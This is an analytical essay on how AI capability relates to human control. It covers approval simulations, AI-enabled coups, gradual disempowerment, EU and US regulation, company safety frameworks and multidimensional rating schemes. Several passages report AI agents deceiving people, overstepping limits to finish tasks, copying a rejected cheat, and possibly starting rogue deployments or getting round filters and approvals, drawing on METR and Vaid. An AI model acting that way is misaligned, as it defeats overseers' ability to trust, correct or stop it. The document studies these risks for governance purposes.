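The simulation's most important assumption is that the agent cannot get round the authorisation. The agent never steals a password, finds a flaw in the approval system or persuades an official to sign early. It waits for 20 units of time and then proceeds, and the simulated officials never refuse. The simulation therefore shows how much time an approval step would add if the agent could not bypass it. It does not test whether an agent could bypass it or whether people would use the extra time well.

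Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has some flaw that a superintelligence would find. Luuk accepts that, if so, restricting the agent's actions would be futile and people would have to rely on its goals. But Luuk replies that the agent would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded, all of which depends on how engineers have built the system. An approval that needs two people with physical keys is harder to bypass than one that needs a click. The reply is reasonable for any given system, though a superintelligence could choose to attack the weakest of thousands.

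### Whose orders the machines obey

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that people who worry about superintelligence confuse capability with power, the ability to change the world. In their view, a machine gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, factories or weapons, and people can decline to do so. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity, that people can keep under control without drastic measures.

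*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees with some of their points, including that benchmarks don't always measure real-world usefulness and that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. But it argues that "normal" is the wrong word because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Even if that is true, capability and power are still distinct. A more serious difficulty is that "people" are not one decision-maker, and some may want to use AI against the rest.

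In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could help people seize control of a country. Anyone who attempts this today needs soldiers and officials, and enough of them may refuse to stop the attempt. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The researchers worry about systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to the law, secret loyalties built in by a developer or intruder, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable models.

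A single score for controllability, like the *k* used earlier, means little until someone specifies who is supposed to be in control. A machine that obeys a would-be dictator without hesitation is very controllable by the dictator, and Gubrud worried about this kind of obedience in 1997. If the machine refuses an illegal order, it becomes less controllable by the person who gave the order and more controllable by the courts and voters who made the law.

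Capability limits this danger somewhat, since a weak system cannot replace an army or a civil service. Plans and hacking skills are not enough to hold a capital city, so a coup would need many human helpers until machines could do much of the physical work. Exclusive access may not last long if competitors build similar systems, but a short lead could be enough for someone ready to use it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

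Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without a coup, a sudden jump in capability or any AI system that seeks power. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easier to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

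In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. People can buy what companies sell mainly because companies need their work and pay them for it. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would fall and strikes would put less pressure on employers. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

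Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a firm that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to one that did not. In the milder version of the scenario, people become richer but have less and less influence over the economy's goals. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

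Even if every AI system in this scenario did exactly what its owner wanted and stopped whenever its owner said so, people as a whole would still lose control in Chin and colleagues' broad sense, which is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Testing each system would not reveal the problem, and it need not begin at a particular level of capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event, and lists the competence of the AI involved as "variable". Systems would have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people, but labour costs and the law would influence when that happened.

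*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A war, a recession or a political backlash could interrupt either process. Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the proceeds before losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their wealth to prevent this, which is plausible but far from certain.

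Oil offers a rough comparison. Governments with large oil revenues need their taxpayers less, and many of them are autocratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its taxpayers less, if they are in place early enough. But oil never replaced Norway's teachers, soldiers and civil servants, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could.

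### Checks that fail together

Good institutions usually rely on several checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this protection would disappear if people gave authority to a superintelligence. Rost imagines a system that sincerely tries to do a limited official job, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty, and that human institutions can suspend or dissolve.

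Few citizens can follow the reasoning behind a central bank's interest-rate decision, but legislators can question the bank's leaders, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still function. Rost argues that this holds only because the bankers and their overseers think in broadly similar ways, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. If nobody could follow an AI system's reasoning even with full access to it, legislators could not judge its explanations, assess its performance or tell when to replace it.

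If three independent checks each miss 20% of serious mistakes, all three miss 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the checks all depend on the same ability to understand the system, they fail on the same occasions, so all three miss 20%.

Rost gives one of the clearest arguments that capability sets an upper limit on control, even with well-designed institutions. One objection is that Rost's choice of standards guarantees this result. The standards come from theories of democratic government, which assume that citizens can understand and contest decisions, and Rost applies them to a system that by definition citizens cannot understand. Rost replies that not everything fails these standards, since central banks largely meet the one for accountability, while software that advises judges on sentencing falls only partly short on legitimacy. That is a fair answer, but the conclusion still depends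 heavily on the assumption that the system's reasoning would be incomprehensible rather than merely hidden. Rost acknowledges that better tools could solve the problem if the reasoning were only hidden.

People can also check some results without following the reasoning behind them. A passenger can tell whether a plane landed safely without understanding how its autopilot works. Rost accepts that judging a system by its record is the most promising way to justify its authority, but points out that a superintelligence might influence the measurements, or be the only one able to tell whether they measured the right things. This danger is greater for a system that manages an economy than for one that designs bridges. Rost therefore suggests giving such systems authority only where people can assess the outcomes.

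The other option is to have AI systems check each other. Rost considers only a single superintelligence and grants that several with different objectives might avoid some of the failures. AI overseers would also narrow the capability gap. But they would restore the lost protection only if their mistakes were independent, and Vaid's agents, most of them sessions of one model, copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Overseers would be less likely to fail together if they came from different developers and could not see each other's verdicts before giving their own.

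## What do laws and company safety policies measure?

Lawmakers and AI companies have to decide which systems need extra precautions, even though researchers haven't settled how capability affects control. They also need criteria that someone can check, and capability is easier to measure than controllability, so most rules start with capability or a rough substitute for it. Many add other criteria.

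### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities.

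A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on another two trillion tokens would put it over the threshold, but users would probably not notice the difference.

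The threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The law therefore relies on the predictions that more computation means more capability and that more capability means more risk. Better training methods make the first prediction less reliable, because a newer model can match an older one with less computation.

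The independent experts who led the drafting of a safety code for these models warned in 2025 that the threshold might soon be out of date. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies. But estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and that most would no longer be among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text.

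The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists seven criteria. Four are the model's size, its training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output it handles. A fifth covers its benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and the tools it can use. The last two are the number of end-users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users. These criteria cover more than a single capability scale would, since two equally capable models can have different tools and customers. But none of them covers whether people can correct or stop the model.

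### The EU's code of practice

Companies can meet their duties under the Act by following a voluntary code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) sorts possible sources of risk into three lists:

- 14 capabilities, such as hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight
- 10 propensities, such as disregarding the law, colluding with other AI systems and resisting changes to its goals
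- 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight

Autonomy appears twice. The code treats the ability to work alone as a capability, and the amount of autonomy people allow as a circumstance.

Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The code defines this as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to a lack of controllability. But to decide whether these risks are acceptable, companies must divide each one into tiers based on capability, and may also include propensities. A company could therefore define its tiers for loss of control without measuring whether its models obey instructions, though it would still have to consider whatever else its risk analysis had found.

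The code also lets a company skip some work, including outside testing, if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and have no known differences in propensities, affordances or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A company that connected the model to the controls of a power station would presumably lose the exemption, even though the model's scores had not changed.

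Another exemption depends only on capability. A company need not follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Thieves would usually have no reason to steal the weaker model. But a model could be worse at most tasks and better at a dangerous one, and the code provides no method for deciding which of the two models is more capable in that case.

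The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can still comply with the rules in ways other than following the code.

### Oversight that depends on the use

The Act's rules on human oversight do not depend on a model's rank. Article 14 in the European Commission's edition applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on how systems are used, such as to choose between job applicants or recognise faces from a distance. An office would have no duty under Article 14 if it used a language model to write party invitations, but it would if it used the same model to rank applicants.

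The amount of oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however accurate the software is, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

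Capability could still matter indirectly. Rost worries about systems becoming so advanced that nobody can understand their reasoning. Overseers probably could not interpret the output of such systems correctly, so Article 14 might in effect rule them out for high-risk uses, however useful they were.

None of this applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

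### California and the US Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, also uses training computation to decide which models it covers. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue threshold spares small companies much of the cost, but it doesn't measure how a model behaves. Developers above it must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight.

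Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this shows an increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. These incidents are defined by the model's behaviour, but computation determines which companies have to report them. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could deceive its developer in the same way without the law applying.

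Members of Congress proposed a similar approach in the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026. ArcaMax reported that the draft used the same revenue threshold and required public frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal yet for the safety of advanced AI, but considered it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws.

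Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, deals more directly with control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bill would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely various harmful AI incidents are, including loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control covers systems that break their operators' rules, pursue goals their operators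 did not intend, or subvert oversight or the means of shutting them down. These criteria describe a system's behavior rather than its capabilities.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Companies' own frameworks set a capability threshold in each of several dangerous domains, instead of using a single capability score, and pair each threshold with safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in a domain needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. These frameworks treat capability as a profile across domains because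 a model can pass one threshold and be far below another.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets thresholds in named domains. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. One threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

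Anthropic tests how much a model would help such people, then decides whether it can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4 under an earlier version of the policy, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways round these filters, and tightens security to make the model harder to steal. The plans it published for these protections in 2024 also included reviewing conversations afterwards for anything the filters had missed.

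These safeguards make it harder for the wrong people to use a dangerous capability, without making the model less capable. They work only if the tests reveal what the model can do, determined users can't get past the filters and nobody steals the model. The threshold and safeguards also assume that Anthropic can control the model, because they address malicious users rather than a model that tries to get around the filters itself.

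Anthropic has a separate threshold for that problem. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. The policy's table calls its entries "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on both. A model that helped to train its own successors might therefore meet it even if a more capable model in a sealed laboratory might not.

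Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that their known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This combination of capability, propensity and safeguards resembles Huang and colleagues' three factors. The first claim treats capability as a limit on risk, because a model that cannot act secretly cannot carry out secret sabotage, whatever its goals. In its policy, Anthropic expects developers to rely heavily on such limits at first, and to need evidence about monitoring and propensities once the risk becomes harder to rule out. A higher capability level therefore removes the simplest reason for thinking that a model is safe, but does not prove that the model is uncontrollable.

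Anthropic has also changed its policy for when safeguards are not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its safeguards therefore depend partly on what competitors do, as well as on its own models' capabilities.

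Anthropic can still choose to pause, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He doesn't list capability, but there would be little need for a pause if capability made no difference.

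### Where to put the threshold

Stix and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are not yet a practical way to prevent loss of control. Experts have not agreed which capabilities a system would need to escape control, what smaller skills make up each one, or how much skill would be dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether an AI that can survive and adapt on its own must also be able to copy itself to pose this risk.

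Even the meaning of "loss of control" varies. The EU code's definition covers any loss of the ability to direct a model reliably, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading, this counts as loss of control under the EU code's definition but not under the report's, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues think the EU code was meant only for more serious cases. They reviewed 130 works and found just 12 scenarios detailed enough to estimate the economic damage.

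Companies can measure what sounds like the same ability in different ways, as their thresholds for automating AI research show. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold was met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Google DeepMind's was met if AI had already made the field progress substantially faster than in the past. A model might replace a junior researcher without speeding up the whole field, or it might speed up the field by doing only the parts of the work it is good at.

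By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold at the time, and its judgments were more subjective than it wanted. The current threshold is much higher. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if companies normally use 3 times as much computation each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined effect equals a 9-fold increase in computation. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This definition is more precise, but a test of a single model cannot measure the pace of progress, which also depends on how companies use their models.

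Stix and colleagues also object that separate thresholds miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a company sets thresholds of 70 out of 100 for both hacking and persuasion. A model that scores 75 for hacking and 10 for persuasion triggers safeguards, while one that scores 65 on both does not. Yet the second model might be better at breaking into a company, because it could talk an employee into revealing a password and then use it. A single total score would catch this case but miss others, such as a model that was extremely good at hacking but poor at everything else.

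### Restricting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on things people can change without first settling which capabilities are dangerous. The first is the deployment context, or what people use a system for and where. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps it choose targets. Some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be off limits whatever the benefits.

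The other two are affordances, which are the resources and opportunities available to a system, and permissions, which are what it may do with them. Together they determine its action surface. An agent might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts. People should give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. They should also consider everything an affordance makes possible. For instance, an agent that can create cloud computing accounts may be able to give itself more computing power.

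This approach avoids some disputes about thresholds, but capability still matters, because working out what an agent could do with an email account requires some idea of how well it writes, plans and persuades. Stix and colleagues also expect their framework to become less effective over time. Tight restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will have reasons to relax them as systems improve. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or get round the restrictions in ways nobody has foreseen, so limits on a system's action surface help most while it lacks the ability to remove them.

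### Assessing companies instead of models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Most risk assessments cover one model at the time of its release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

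METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When tasks were hard, agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as though they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

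METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

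The agents' weakness in particular abilities, such as stealth, limited the danger here. A general score that rose with their programming skill would have been little help in identifying that weakness. The result could also change without a new model, for example if a company gave its existing agents more access or stopped checking their work.

The assessment was voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its confidential information, and METR would not have revealed the withdrawal. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so its findings do not show whether the companies with the most capable agents had the least control over them. To show this, METR would have to publish separate results for each company, which would give companies that expected to do badly a reason not to take part.

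## What could replace the single scale, and what is the case for keeping it?

Regulators and companies that find a capability threshold too crude usually add other criteria to it. Some researchers would instead describe AI systems differently from the start. Their proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same three systems: AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence; a chat assistant whose user reads each reply; and a coding agent that changes a company's software overnight, unattended.

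Suppose the assistant and the agent run on the same language model. On the single scale, AlphaFold ranks lowest because it is narrow, and the other two rank almost equally. But the company has much more reason to worry about the agent, which could do damage before anyone noticed.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" because people differ too much for there to be one human level, and because an AI will be far above people in some abilities while still below them in others. His "full" AGI can learn new skills and do essentially everything that top experts can do, without help, which is a test no single person could pass.

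Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, "Engineering the future", gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier.

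AlphaFold has only intelligence, while the chat assistant has intelligence and generality. The coding agent has both and is also autonomous, which brings it close to the combination Aguirre wants to prohibit for now, although agents don't yet match top experts at everything. Its owner could argue that an agent confined to one company's code is narrow. Whether that is right depends on whether generality is judged by what the model can do or by the job it is given.

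Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre proposes regulatory tiers based on how many of the properties are strong. A system with no strong properties would face no special requirements, and a system with one would face rules that depended on its use. If two were strong, developers would have to register the system and submit it to independent audits. If all three were strong, they would need a national authority's approval before training it. Aguirre would also ban any model above a fixed limit on computation until countries agreed to raise the limit.

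Counting how many of the three properties a system has produces a single scale again, from zero to three. The Morris worm was autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, so it would share a tier with AlphaFold, although people could easily stop AlphaFold but not the worm. Controllability is not one of the three properties. Aguirre deals with it separately, arguing that people should make the important decisions and that whatever a system does alone should come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do it for much larger ones.

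### A profile of four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on each of four properties and don't add up the results:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system acts without outside direction
- **Efficacy:** how much it can affect its surroundings
- **Goal complexity:** how well it can break down and pursue complicated goals
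- **Generality:** how many kinds of task it can do

Efficacy depends on how much influence a system has and where it has it. A system with limited influence scores 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects. Software that recommends trades therefore has less efficacy than software that carries them out.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
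|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaFold would get low ratings throughout, since it does one task and scientists decide what to do with its predictions. A current chat assistant's ratings would resemble those of ChatGPT-3.5, but with higher goal complexity. The coding agent's would resemble those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but its autonomy rating would be at least 4 because nobody is awake to make the critical decisions. The assistant and the agent would therefore have different profiles even though they share a model.

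Some of the ratings are debatable. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy rating as Claude with tools, although it only chooses moves in a game. The coding agent's efficacy is also hard to rate, because the scheme has no category for actions that need no human intermediary but don't touch a physical object, such as deleting a customer database.

The profile is useful mainly because each property calls for a different precaution. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to override it. Greater efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Goal complexity affects how people can check a system's work. They can compare a summary with one written by a person, but they have no such reference for a long-term plan. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough. A hospital that knew only a system's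 total score would not know which of these precautions to strengthen.

### Who decides and who is responsible

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes dimensions that track authority (who makes the decisions), autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (who is responsible for the results). Capability is not one of them. A bank's fraud software might flag suspicious payments for staff to review, or decline them itself. It is equally autonomous in both cases, but it has more authority in the second and needs stronger safeguards.

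Authority can also shift without anyone choosing it. A hospital may introduce a diagnostic program as an adviser, but if doctors almost never overrule it, the program is in effect making the decisions. Engin and Hand want organisations to watch for such changes, and for the point when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

AlphaFold has little authority, because biologists choose which predictions to test and their laboratory is responsible for the results. The chat assistant has little authority as long as its user judges the answers, and more if the user pastes them straight into a report. The staff can't check all of the coding agent's work if it writes more code in a night than they can read in a day. If the code fails, the employee who set the task, the company and the model's developer may blame each other.

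Engin and Hand still want categories, but with movable boundaries. Doctors, for example, combine height and weight into the body mass index (BMI) and classify anyone at 25 or above as overweight. Lenders move a boundary of this kind when they demand a higher credit score during a recession. Engin and Hand admit that rules that change too often would confuse everyone. Leaving out capability is another drawback, because a clumsy coding agent and one that could break into the payroll system would have the same position if their employer gave them the same authority, autonomy and accountability.

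### Subtracting control from capability

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) compares what AI can do with society's ability to control it:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the capability of AI systems at time *t*, counting only abilities with serious consequences. *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two is broader than the difference in ability between a system and its immediate overseer.

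AlphaFold has few abilities that anyone needs to restrain, so its gap is small. The chat assistant and the coding agent have the same underlying abilities, but the agent's gap would depend heavily on whether the company keeps backups, runs an overnight monitor and can undo changes. A better monitor would narrow the gap without making the agent less capable.

The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities have the same units, and neither has an agreed measure. In their article, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki therefore treat the gap as conceptual shorthand. Engels and colleagues put AI systems and their overseers on one scale by giving both Elo ratings, but those ratings apply only to particular games.

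Even if the gap between capability and control could be measured, readers would need to consider its value as well as its trend. If capability rose from 50 to 60 while control rose from 70 to 75, the gap (capability minus control) would grow from −20 to −15, but control would still be ahead. A gap that never changed could also be unsafe the whole time.

### Superintelligence with limits built in

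Microsoft's description of the AI it wants to build includes limits on the system. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 post, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He describes such a system on Microsoft's website as "designed to remain controllable". A newspaper version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), calls for superintelligence in specific domains that stays permanently subordinate to humanity. The news report *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible* quotes him as ruling out an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy".

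AlphaFold comes closest to this description, since it far outperforms people in one domain and has almost no autonomy. To fit it, the chat assistant would probably have to specialise, perhaps in medicine, and become much better in that field. The coding agent is already specialised, but its owner would have to limit what it does overnight.

Humanist superintelligence is a useful design goal because it gives engineers a reason to sacrifice some generality and autonomy. But it is not evidence that people can control a superintelligence, because if Microsoft built one and lost control of it, the system would not count as humanist. A superintelligence confined to one domain also falls short of the usual definition, which requires superiority in nearly all domains. Microsoft could therefore fully achieve its goal without refuting those who think people could not control a general superintelligence.

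### The price of more dimensions

Adding dimensions makes systems harder to rank. Suppose two systems have random, unrelated scores on *k* dimensions, with no ties. The first system has a 1/2 chance of winning on each dimension, so it wins on all of them with probability (1/2)^*k*. The second has the same chance, which gives

probability that one system beats the other on everything = 2 × (1/2)^*k* = 2^(1−*k*)

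If scores on different dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems scores higher on every dimension is 50% for two dimensions, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. With ten it is about 0.2%, so almost no pair has a clear winner.

Real dimensions are correlated, which makes it easier to rank systems across several of them. If scores on four dimensions follow bell curves and each pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, one of two systems beats the other on all four 40% of the time. Coarse ratings also help if a system can tie on one dimension and still rank higher. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, three of the six pairs can then be ranked. Claude with tools matches or beats AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every property and beats them on most, and the Waymo car beats AlphaGo on all four. The other three pairs have no overall winner. For example, the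 car beats Claude on autonomy and efficacy, but Claude is more general.

Often, no one needs an overall ranking. A city deciding how closely to monitor a self-driving car doesn't need to know whether the car ranks above a chatbot. The lack of an overall ranking matters more to a regulator who can inspect only ten systems this year and has to choose which ones, or to a legislature that wants one rule for everybody. Four properties with six levels each give 1,296 possible profiles (6⁴), too many for a law to treat each one separately.

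### What a composite score hides

The obvious remedy is to measure many things and then combine them. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does this with ten dimensions, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and the ability to revise itself. Each gets a score *x* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

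index = (*x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀)^(1/*W*)

*W* is the sum of the weights. Because the scores are multiplied, a very low score on one dimension drags down the whole index, so a serious weakness is harder to offset than in an ordinary average.

The index still hides large differences. Suppose three agents score 0.6 on eight of the dimensions and differ only on autonomy and on how accurately they judge what is true, which have equal weights:

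| Agent | Autonomy | Accuracy about the world | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The first agent works alone for long periods using bad information, while the third is usually right and often stops for help. They have the same index, even though a manager would want to supervise them very differently.

A score of zero on any weighted dimension makes the whole index zero. AlphaFold, the chat assistant and the coding agent would all score zero if none of them could revise itself, so the index would not distinguish between them. Chojecki's example, with invented numbers, gives an agent with no self-revision an index of 0.40, but the formula would make it zero.

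Chojecki's measure of autonomy creates a different problem for oversight. An agent scores higher the more actions it takes without interruption, up to a maximum. If the maximum is 100 actions and an agent usually takes 80, it scores 0.8. If its owner then requires a person's approval after every ten actions, the score falls to 0.1. An index of 0.60 would drop to about 0.49, although the agent would be no less able and its owner would have more control over it. A developer who wanted a higher index would have a reason to remove the approvals.

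Chojecki adds separate thresholds to the index, which a system must also pass to reach a given level. "Full AGI" requires at least 0.90 for both autonomy and planning. These thresholds restore some of the detail the index loses, but they also make autonomy part of the definition of AGI, as OpenAI's definition does.

Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent at the "baby AGI" level will eventually become superintelligent. One condition is that every score below its threshold rises by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources the agent uses. For example, a planning score that starts at 0.7 and gains at least 0.01 per unit reaches a threshold of 0.9 within 20 units. The proof therefore assumes steady progress, which people who doubt the conclusion would dispute.

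### The case for one scale

A single capability scale avoids some of these problems because it does not try to measure oversight. Benchmark scores also tend to rise and fall together, so one number loses less information about capability than it would about a mixture of ability, permission and responsibility.

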